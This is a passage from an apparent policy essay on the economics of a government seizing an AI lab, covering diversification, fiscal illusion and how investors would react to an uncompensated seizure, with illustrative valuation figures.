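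Kaplow also argued that investors can often protect themselves by spreading their money across many assets. This protects a pension fund with 1 percent of its money in an AI lab much better than an engineer whose savings are mostly unvested shares in that lab.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recognized a further problem with not paying compensation: a government that ignores costs outside its own budget, known as fiscal illusion, may take too much property if it doesn't have to pay. It might seize a lab for a small public benefit, even if the lab lost $300 billion in value when its researchers left. Having to pay $920 billion would force officials to ask whether the lab was worth that much under public ownership.

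Investors would also respond long before any seizure. If they saw a 5 percent chance each year that the government would take the illustrative lab without paying, the lab would be worth about $0.71 trillion instead of $0.92 trillion, and it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. It might build its next data center or move some of its research abroad, and its owners could spend money on lawsuits and campaigns instead of computers. A government that needed the lab's cooperation to understand its models, keep its staff and secure its weights could lose far more from that resistance than it saved on compensation.
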